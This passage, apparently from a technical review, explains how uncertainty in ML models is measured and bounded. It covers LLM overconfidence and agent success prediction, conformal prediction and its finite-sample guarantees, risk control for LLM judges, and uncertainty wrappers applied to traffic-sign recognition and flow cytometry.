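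Experiments on small models fit this account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, the model's confidence was close to its accuracy. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which train it on rewards or preferences, made it overconfident. The paper suggests correcting this with a further round of supervised fine-tuning.

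A developer can also make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests this on three models with roughly two to four billion parameters. Rewarding only correctness led to the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score gave well-calibrated confidence in a Qwen 2.5 model trained on mathematics problems. The other models and datasets showed similar trends, except in one case where many answers had an invalid format.

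Such rewards can only affect confidence values that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models nearly always state one of a few high values, and that this persists throughout reinforcement learning. A model that hardly ever states 0.4 is rarely rewarded for doing so when it would be accurate. Fine-tuning the model on a balanced range of confidence values before reinforcement learning reduced calibration error and improved discrimination with five reinforcement-learning algorithms, tested on 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed about the same.

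Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident falsehoods on how benchmarks score answers. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

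This scoring explains why a model guesses, but it explains less well why the model then claims to be 95 per cent sure, since these benchmarks ignore any confidence stated with the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* offers another reason for such claims, which is that human raters often prefer confident answers and reward models trained on their judgements learn to favour them. Better scoring would not remove all errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a well-calibrated pretrained model must make some. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect it to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

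Correcting stated confidence after training can work very well, as measured by ECE. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with a success rate observed on labelled data and never maps a higher confidence to a lower rate. For five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ECE fell from typically 60–90 per cent to low single digits. The models must have been wrong on most questions while claiming to be nearly certain for ECE to start that high. The correction needed little data, but how well it works in use depends on how closely that data resembles users' questions.

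### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's confidence applies to a long series of actions rather than a single answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such confidence on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. They used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. One agent did the task, and another built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code.

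| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Agents that had not seen the code did slightly better than those that had, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code leads the reviewing agent to give higher estimates. Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

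For GPT, this instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount for successes as for failures. Correcting the original estimates with Platt scaling did far better on ECE, reducing it to 0.01. That is suspiciously low, because with 100 tasks, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated constant estimate miss the observed success rate by nearly 0.04 on average. The correction was probably fitted to these same tasks. Even if calibration stayed nearly perfect on new tasks, the estimates would still have very little ability to tell good code from bad, because Platt scaling keeps them in the same order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.58.

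During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The fall was similar whether or not the task succeeded. Agreement between models also did little to identify correct predictions. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

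*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds overconfidence with all three methods it tests, and attributes it to agents justifying actions they have already chosen. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini's estimates in the study by Kaddour and colleagues averaged 99 per cent before any work had begun. *Uncertainty Decomposition* recommends using stated confidence to rank cases, and recalibrating it before treating it as a probability. That is sensible where the ranking is good, which a developer has to check first by measuring AUROC on the intended task.

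### SPROUT: several measures and one decision

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to get more out of weak signals by combining them. Its program, SPROUT, runs alongside a classifier and withholds outputs that appear to be wrong. SPROUT calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some use the classifier's own probabilities, others check whether different classifiers agree with it, and one tests whether the input looks unfamiliar. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses these measures to determine whether to withhold the output.

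Zoppi and colleagues trained the random forest on the results of eight classifiers on 29 datasets, mostly of computer-network attacks and hardware failures, and tested it on four others. In the best case, logistic regression, a simple classifier, was wrong on 22.63 per cent of one network dataset. SPROUT withheld 22.64 per cent of the classifier's outputs, including every wrong one. In a weaker case, a decision tree was wrong on 14.8 per cent of cases. SPROUT withheld half of these errors, but 40 per cent of the outputs it withheld were right. About 8.4 per cent of the outputs it did not withhold were wrong.

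Measures that compare the predictions of several classifiers accounted for 87 per cent of the importance in the random forest's decisions, while the classifier's own highest probability accounted for less than 3 per cent. This suggests that disagreement between classifiers is a better warning of error than low confidence. These comparisons may also explain the perfect result, because SPROUT includes strong classifiers of its own. If one of them was nearly always right on that dataset, comparing predictions with it could reveal every mistake of the logistic regression, but the developer could then have used that classifier instead. SPROUT only decides whether to accept or withhold a prediction, and does not give a probability of error or a bound on the errors it misses.

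### What a good score is worth at a stop sign

ECE and the Brier score are poor at distinguishing a good estimate from a useless one when a component is rarely wrong. The recogniser discussed earlier is wrong on 10 per cent of images in fog, 0.1 per cent of other images and 0.298 per cent overall. The table compares three estimates it could give.

| Estimated chance of error | ECE | Brier score |
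|---|---|---|
| 0 for every image | 0.00298 | 0.00298 |
| 0.298% for every image | 0 | 0.00297 |
| 10% in fog, 0.1% elsewhere | 0 | 0.00278 |

A recogniser that always reports 100 per cent confidence but is wrong 0.3 per cent of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3 per cent. This is lower than the 1.3 per cent that made temperature scaling famous. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. For this recogniser, the score improves by only 7 per cent when the uncertainty estimate separates fog from clear weather.

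A low ECE on enough representative data is evidence that, on average, errors among outputs with similar confidence are about as frequent as stated. It does not show that this holds in a particular condition, such as fog. Good resolution or a high AUROC is evidence that the controller can use the confidence to choose which outputs to accept. None of these scores sets an upper limit on the error rate at a stated confidence level, and all of them apply only to conditions like those of the test.

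A developer can still build such a limit from a model's confidence by using it to sort outputs into groups. In the example at the start, outputs with a confidence of 0.9 were wrong 13 per cent of the time, and those with 0.6 were wrong 37 per cent. If the developer fixed these two groups in advance, the formula of Gupta and colleagues gives upper limits of 18.7 and 44.4 per cent on their error rates, with 99 per cent confidence that both hold. The model's confidence scores had implied error rates of 10 and 40 per cent. With ten times as many labelled outputs and the same observed error rates, the limit for the more confident group would fall to about 14.4 per cent.

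## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into prediction sets with a marginal coverage that the developer chooses, such as 90 per cent, if the calibration and operational cases are exchangeable. In split conformal prediction, the most common form, the developer trains the model on one part of the labelled data and calibrates it on the rest.

### From scores to sets

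The developer needs a score for every possible answer, with higher scores for answers that fit the image less well. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with one minus the probability that the model gives the answer. If the stop-sign recogniser gives "sign" a probability of 0.9, then "sign" has a score of 0.1 and "no sign" a score of 0.9. To get a coverage of 1 − α from *n* calibration cases, the developer takes three steps:

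1. Calculate the score of the true answer in each calibration case.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position *k* as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For each new image, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the true answers in nine calibration images have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70. For 90 per cent coverage, *k* is 9 and the threshold is 0.70. A new image with a probability of 0.9 for "sign" gets a set with only that answer. An image with a probability of 0.6 gets both answers, since their scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the vehicle can treat this set as a warning. With a threshold below 0.5, some sets would be empty, and the vehicle should treat those as warnings too. For 95 per cent coverage, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the developer must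 output both answers for every image.

### Why the coverage holds

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images drawn without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. A sequence of successive frames from one approach to a junction, followed by frames from another approach, is not exchangeable.

Now add the score of a new image's true answer to the *n* calibration scores, and assume there are no ties. By exchangeability, every ordering of these scores is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the *k*th calibration score, which means that its rank is at most *k*. Therefore

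P(true answer is in the set) = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Without ties, the coverage can exceed 1 − α by at most 1/(*n* + 1), because *k* is rounded up to a whole number. Ties can only increase the coverage further.

The proof also shows why the formula for *k* uses *n* + 1. *Distribution-Free Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (Dieuleveut and Zaffran, 2024) describes this correction as adding one infinite score to the list, as a worst case. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 99.9 per cent, the correction moves the threshold from the 999th score to the 1,000th. Without it, the coverage would be 999/1,001, or about 99.8 per cent, and the error rate would be about twice what the developer intended.

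The proof does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid coverage, but the resulting sets are useless because they are random samples of the possible answers.

Like accuracy, overall coverage can be 99 per cent even if the sets leave out "sign" for every image of a sign, because few images contain one. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that developers can obtain coverage for each true answer by calibrating on only the cases with that answer. (As explained earlier, they cannot obtain coverage for each individual input.) If the developer calibrates the score of "sign" on images of signs, the sets will leave out "sign" for at most a share α of signs on average. Whenever a set includes "sign", the vehicle either stops or receives a warning. The method therefore directly limits the probability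 of missing a sign without a warning, without separate estimates of the recogniser's error rate and the quality of its warnings.

### The one predictor that goes into use

The probability *k*/(*n* + 1) is an average over new images and over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The developer usually draws one set, calculates one threshold and puts it into every vehicle. If that set happened to contain too few difficult images, the threshold will be too low for as long as it is used.

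For continuous scores, the coverage of the deployed predictor follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent. They consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

Safety targets are often much stricter. Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration images of stop signs and wants 99.9 per cent coverage. The threshold is then the largest of the 1,000 scores. It is too low if every calibration score falls among the lowest 99.9 per cent of all scores that signs would produce in operation. Each score does so with probability 0.999, so the probability that the deployed predictor falls short is

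0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The average guarantee still holds, because the other 63 per cent of calibration sets give more coverage than the target. But about one calibration set in seven gives an error rate above 0.2 per cent, twice the intended rate.

A developer who wants 99 per cent confidence in the deployed predictor can keep using the largest score and collect more images until 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.01. This takes 4,603 images, as many as the classical calculation requires for a test without failures. Vovk notes that his guarantee closely resembles the usual bound from held-out test data. But a recogniser passes a failure-free test only if it gets every sign right, whereas in conformal calibration the developer raises the threshold until every set includes "sign". Even a mediocre recogniser can therefore reach the target, though it will give more warnings.

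If the threshold is the largest score, a single mislabelled image can set it far too high. Suppose somebody labels a red poster as a stop sign, and the recogniser correctly gives "sign" a probability of 0.001. The threshold then rises to 0.999, and nearly every image produces a warning. Using the second-largest score avoids this, but 99 per cent confidence then requires about 6,600 images.

### Small calibration sets

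Medical researchers often have far fewer cases. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the average guarantee assumes frequent recalibration with fresh data, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They trained a model to distinguish nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it repeatedly with small samples and a coverage target of 90 per cent. With 10 calibration images, 19 per cent of the resulting predictors had less than 85 per cent coverage. The beta distribution predicts almost the same figure, 0.85¹⁰ or 19.7 per cent. With 200 images, they no longer saw coverage below 85 per cent, although its theoretical probability is still about 1.5 per cent.

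The same problem affects warning systems. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, aim to guarantee that robots rarely enter an unsafe situation without an alert. Suppose a developer has recorded 30 dangerous situations and wants the system to miss at most 5 per cent. The conformal threshold is the largest of the 30 scores, and the miss rate, averaged over possible sets of recordings, is at most 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. This average is guaranteed, whereas an ordinary test on 30 cases could not establish a 5 per cent limit with high confidence. However, the chance that a particular deployed system misses more than 5 per cent can be as high as 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent.

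In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) address this for surrogate models, which replace slow engineering simulations with fast approximations. An aircraft designer may want to know how wrong such a model is in one region of the aircraft, where there are few simulated or measured data. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues change the calibration step so that the guarantee concerns the coverage of a single predictor. They show that this guarantee converges to the standard one as the calibration set grows, and they provide software that works with common conformal prediction libraries.

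This makes the guarantee more relevant to small datasets, but the guarantee is still weak for them. Vovk's condition for the deployed predictor is exact when scores are continuous. If the threshold is the largest of 30 scores, a developer can claim at most 90.5 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, and with 10 scores at most 74 per cent. To claim more, the developer must collect more data, make assumptions about the distribution of the scores, or include every possible answer in the prediction set.

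*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) adds that several papers on the safety of control systems have misinterpreted guarantees for the deployed predictor, especially when each trial can only succeed or fail. If the controller is fixed, there is no prediction set to adjust, so an engineer can count failures and calculate an ordinary upper confidence bound on the probability of failure.

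### Risk control and abstention

Coverage can also be high even when the outputs on which a vehicle acts are often wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 prediction sets, 900 contain both "sign" and "no sign" and 100 contain a single answer. At 99 per cent coverage, ten sets are wrong, and all ten must be single answers, because a set with both answers always includes the correct one. A vehicle that acts on single answers would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem.

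Risk control lets the developer bound the error rate that matters, such as the selective error among accepted outputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version called Learn then Test. The developer lists candidate settings, such as thresholds on the uncertainty estimate above which the model abstains. For each setting, the developer uses the calibration set to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the target, and keeps the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The developer can then choose the remaining setting that abstains least. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen setting's error rate is within the target. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this one applies to the system deployed, and Kladny and colleagues exempt such methods from their general criticism.

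For a single threshold fixed in advance, the calculation is the same as in reliability testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the selective error is at most 1 per cent, the calibration set must contain 299 accepted outputs if none is wrong, 473 if one is wrong and 628 if two are wrong.

When the target error rate is low, the choice of statistical test greatly affects how much data is needed. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Angelopoulos and Bates give as the easiest option, requires about 2.3 million accepted outputs without an error to establish with 99 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. The sharper test they recommend requires 4,603.

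Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If a developer tested 100 unsafe thresholds independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, it raises the number of accepted outputs required without an error from 299 to 757.

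Fixed-sequence testing often needs less calibration data. The developer puts the thresholds in order before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full 5 per cent level and stops at the first one that fails. To approve any unsafe threshold, the procedure must first approve the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. The order matters because a very strict threshold may accept fewer than 299 outputs, which is too few to pass, and putting it first would end the procedure at once.

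### Judges that retrieve or abstain

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another's answers are correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies risk control to such a judge. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the judge gives to "True" and "False". The judge first assesses an answer without searching the web, and the system accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

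Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. For each split, they searched the calibration half for the pair of thresholds that accepted the most verdicts while keeping a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate within the target. Averaged over the 100 splits, the error rate among accepted verdicts never exceeded the target.

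But the proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, not one found by searching the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and apply a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs considered, which can number up to a million. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted with and without the correction when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

| Dataset | Target 10%, uncorrected | Target 10%, corrected | Target 20%, uncorrected | Target 20%, corrected |
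|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

The effect of the correction depends on how far the judge's error rate is below the target. If the system accepts all 1,000 calibration verdicts, the uncorrected bound meets a 20 per cent target when at most about 18 per cent of them are wrong. The corrected bound meets it only when no more than about 13 or 14 per cent are wrong. The judge's error rate on PopQA is low enough, at about 12 per cent, but on NQ-Open it is 22 per cent if the judge never abstains.

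Badshah and colleagues expect the true effect to be much smaller, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same verdicts. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Their main results do not settle the question either, because the guarantee is that at least 95 per cent of calibrations meet the target, and an average error rate of 18 per cent over 100 divisions does not show how many exceeded 20 per cent. A simpler remedy would be to choose the pair using one part of the labelled data and test only that pair on the rest. This needs no correction, but it leaves less data for each step.

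The labels also limit the guarantee. In the main experiments, another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, so the bound applies to disagreement with that model. On HotpotQA with a 20 per cent target, most of the apparent benefit of web search came from the second prompt rather than the search results. The uncorrected procedure accepted 5 per cent of verdicts without a second prompt, 57 per cent with a second prompt but no search results, and 74 per cent with the same prompt and search results.

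### Large sets at high safety levels

Even with plenty of calibration data, the prediction sets may be too large to use. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) applied conformal prediction to leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and concluded that it did not provide the guarantees that safety-critical applications would require.

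They relate this result to top-*k* accuracy, the share of images for which the true answer is among the model's *k* most probable answers. If the true answer is outside a model's top ten for one image in 200, sets limited to its ten most probable answers can have at most 99.5 per cent coverage. Reaching 99.9 per cent requires larger sets for some images, but calibration alone cannot determine which ones. It can only lower the threshold for including an answer, for all images, until enough sets contain the true answer.

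Defenders of conformal prediction reply that a large set accurately reflects a weak model. *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (2024) notes that a network with low accuracy can still reach 90 per cent coverage, but tends to need much larger sets because it is uncertain about the true answer. On this view, the ImageNet result is about the classifiers, and it is useful because a developer can learn from it that a classifier is not good enough.

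The reply is right about the coverage guarantee, which doesn't limit the size of the sets, but their size also depends on the score. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) achieved coverage on ImageNet with sets that were often five to ten times smaller than those from a baseline based on Platt scaling. A large set may therefore result from a poor choice of score, even when the model is good. A small set doesn't show that the model is reliable on that image, either. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to provide too little coverage for difficult groups of cases. They describe an alternative score that adds up the probabilities of the answers, from the most probable down to the true one.

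How much a large set matters also depends on who receives it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) argues for showing the sets to people, who can use their own knowledge to choose among the remaining answers. A doctor may find it helpful to have the possible types of a tissue sample narrowed from nine to three. The stop-sign recogniser has only two possible answers, so any set with more than one answer contains both and can serve only as a warning.

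## What does an uncertainty wrapper guarantee?

An uncertainty wrapper leaves a model's output unchanged and adds an upper bound on how often the model is wrong in similar conditions. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in 2019 and illustrated it with traffic-sign recognition. A wrapper might give a bound of 4 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence, on the recogniser's error rate when it is dark and the lens is wet. The bound applies to the average over all such cases and depends on calibration data that represent them.

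### Building a wrapper

A wrapper treats the model as a black box and uses other information about the situation. Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that the inputs a model needs to find the right answer are not necessarily those that help to predict its errors. For example, a rain sensor cannot detect a stop sign, but its readings can help to predict whether the camera will miss one.

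The developer first lists conditions that may make images harder to classify. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses nine for traffic signs: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. The vehicle must be able to measure each condition, either with a sensor or a second network trained for the purpose.

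The developer then runs the recogniser on labelled images, records which outputs are wrong, and builds a decision tree from the results. A standard algorithm searches for the yes-or-no question about one condition that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. It divides the images by the answer and repeats the search within each part. Each final part is called a leaf and has a few readable conditions that describe it, such as "dark, light rain, clean lens".

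The error rates in these leaves tend to be misleading because the algorithm chose its questions to fit the same images. The developer therefore sorts a separate calibration set into the leaves and counts the errors again. If a leaf contains *n* calibration cases and *k* errors, its upper bound *U* is the error rate at which so few errors would be improbable:

P(at most *k* errors in *n* cases, if the error rate is *U*) = α.

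The confidence level is 1 − α. In operation, the wrapper follows the tree to the leaf that matches the current conditions and reports that leaf's bound.

Only the calibration data need to represent the conditions in which the system operates. In a study of pedestrian detection, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, 2022) grew their decision tree from simulated images in which all kinds of weather were equally common, so that rare conditions appeared often enough. For calibration, they sampled the weather from ten years of German observations.

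### Three sources of uncertainty

Wrappers separate three reasons why an output may be wrong. Uncertainty from model fit comes from the limits of the model and remains even when the image is good. Rain, dirt and similar conditions add uncertainty from input quality. Uncertainty from scope compliance arises because the system may be operating outside its application scope.

A leaf's bound covers uncertainty from both model fit and input quality. The bound for dry days with a clean lens mainly reflects the model's limits, and comparing it with the bounds of other leaves shows how much uncertainty poor images add. A separate estimate *s* is needed for the probability that the current case lies outside the application scope. If the scope is limited to Germany, for instance, the vehicle's position shows whether it is still there.

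In their work on safety arguments, Kläs and colleagues combine a bound for use within the scope with the probability of leaving it. Their formula, applied to a single leaf, is

uncertainty estimate = *U*(1 − *s*) + *s*.

The formula counts every out-of-scope output as wrong, because nobody can representatively test the infinitely many inputs outside the scope. If a leaf's bound is 0.46 per cent and there is a 1 per cent chance (*s*) that the car has crossed into France, the estimate is about 1.46 per cent. Most of that comes from *s*, which Kläs and colleagues say usually cannot be derived from statistics alone. When experts have to judge *s*, the stated confidence level holds for the whole estimate only if they were cautious enough.

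### How many cases does a leaf need?

When a leaf has no errors, its bound is 1 − α^(1/*n*), as in a reliability test without failures. With *n* = 2,000 calibration cases and α = 0.0001 (99.99 per cent confidence), this is about 0.46 per cent. The wrapper cannot report a lower uncertainty for that leaf, however good the recogniser is. Three errors in the 2,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.79 per cent, although the observed error rate would be 0.15 per cent.

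Bounding a leaf's error rate at 0.1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 6,905 cases without an error. This confidence applies to a single leaf, but a vehicle relies on many leaves. A controller that acts only where the bound is low is also especially likely to select leaves that had few errors by luck, so the developer should want all the bounds to hold simultaneously.

The simplest way to achieve this is to divide the permitted chance of a mistake among the leaves, as the Bonferroni correction does for thresholds. With 20 leaves, each bound may have a 0.005 per cent chance of being too low, instead of 0.1 per cent. Each leaf then needs 9,899 cases without an error, or about 198,000 in all. This is only 43 per cent more cases per leaf than without the joint guarantee, so the total is large mainly because there are 20 leaves.

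These totals assume that the cases are spread evenly across the leaves. If the rarest leaf makes up 1 per cent of operation, a representative sample needs about 990,000 cases to include 9,899 from that leaf. Each bound depends only on the cases in its own leaf, so a developer can avoid needing such a large sample by collecting extra images in rare conditions, provided those images are typical of their leaf.

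As in any test that allows no failures, the recogniser must also be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were half the bound, it would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of getting all 9,899 cases in a leaf right.

### Traffic signs: wrappers and deep ensembles

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared a wrapper with deep ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) on traffic-sign recognition. The wrapper's Brier score was slightly worse, probably because an ensemble processes the image itself, so its networks may give different outputs for an unusual sign even when none of the wrapper's conditions applies.

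In return, the wrapper provides a confidence level and a reason that people can read. An engineer who sees a high bound for "dark, steamed-up lens" can install a lens heater, whereas disagreement among five networks suggests no particular remedy. Gerber and colleagues report that wrappers were especially useful in the comparison under non-ideal conditions, such as limited training data. A developer could also combine the two methods by including the ensemble's disagreement among the conditions used to grow the tree.

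### Several images of one sign

A vehicle photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, so its recogniser can take a majority vote over the outputs. Groß and colleagues tested this on series of ten images from a German traffic-sign collection, with realistic weather and lens problems added. The recogniser misclassified 7.89 per cent of single images. A majority vote over all outputs so far reduced this to 5.57 per cent on average and to 3.69 per cent at the tenth image.

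When a system votes over its classifications of several images, the result needs its own uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the estimates for the single images assumes that errors are independent, but fog that hides a sign in one image probably hides it in the next. Taking the lowest estimate tends to select one that is too low by chance. Taking the highest is cautious but loses much of the benefit of voting.

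Groß and colleagues instead grew a new tree to predict the vote's errors. They added four conditions: the share of outputs that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different outputs, and the total certainty of the agreeing outputs. In the table, overconfidence is the part of the calibration error that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

| Output | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
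|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper, latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The share of agreeing outputs accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, and adding the total certainty as well lowered it to 0.0356. For 65.9 per cent of cases, the new wrapper's upper bound on the error rate was 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and covered about half as many cases.

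The absence of overconfidence is encouraging, because the test images showed different signs from the calibration images. But the 0.72 per cent bound assumes that the 109,760 calibration images are independent, when they were made from 392 series by adding 28 sets of conditions to each. If the model classified the images in each series either all correctly or all incorrectly, the bound would be at least about 1.7 per cent, even with no errors. The added conditions provide some information, so the right figure probably lies between these two.

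The 99.9 per cent confidence also applies to each leaf separately. The decision tree could be up to eight splits deep, which allows as many as 256 leaves. With that many, the chance that at least one leaf's bound is too low could be as high as 26 per cent.

### Abrupt changes at the edge of a leaf

Two nearly identical cases can fall into different leaves. Gerber and colleagues give an example from the pedestrian study in which the estimate jumps from 16 to 43 per cent when the distance to the pedestrian increases from 11.450 to 11.451 metres. Both figures can be correct as averages over their leaves. But if errors become steadily more common with distance, 16 per cent is too high for pedestrians at close range and too low for those just before the boundary.

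Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth such jumps. One was a random forest. Two others, fuzzy and soft trees, let a case near a boundary belong partly to the leaves on both sides, and the last two average several of these trees. The researchers tested all five on about 400,000 simulated images with a pedestrian detector that was wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
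|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.1218 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.076 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.1380 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.107 |
| Several soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.108 |

Only the random forest improved the Brier score. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the smoother methods are biased towards overconfidence, but the way the score is divided probably exaggerates this bias. Overconfidence is measured by comparing each estimate with the error rate among the cases that received it. An ordinary tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, while a soft tree can give almost every case its own. A group of one case has an error rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, so even an accurate estimate of 30 per cent looks far too low whenever the output is wrong. The results fit this explanation, because almost all of the soft tree's Brier score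 appears as calibration error. Sorting the estimates into bins would have allowed a fairer comparison.

Smoothing removes the guarantee, though. A weighted average of two leaves' bounds, such as 29.5 per cent, halfway between 16 and 43, is not itself a bound on the error rate of any group of cases. To keep the guarantee, a developer could group cases by their smoothed estimates and then calculate a bound for each group from fresh calibration data.

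### Blood cells and dependent data

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from roads to flow cytometry, a technique that passes blood cells one by one through a laser beam. Small neural networks used the resulting signals to identify lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and three of their subtypes. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements each.

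Adding conditions suited to the task improved some of the estimates. For natural killer cells, the subtype with the most errors, the Brier score fell from 0.00511 to 0.00429 when the wrapper also used how densely similar cells clustered in the same sample and whether their labels agreed. Growing separate trees for positive and negative outputs also helped. Separate trees would suit the stop-sign recogniser too, because only its "no sign" outputs can be dangerous.

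The wrapper added up the estimates for single cells to give a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. The ranges tended to be wide for samples in which the network's count differed visibly from the manual count. The network was right in one of these samples, where the manual labels were less accurate, but wrong in another, where the range was too narrow to include the true share.

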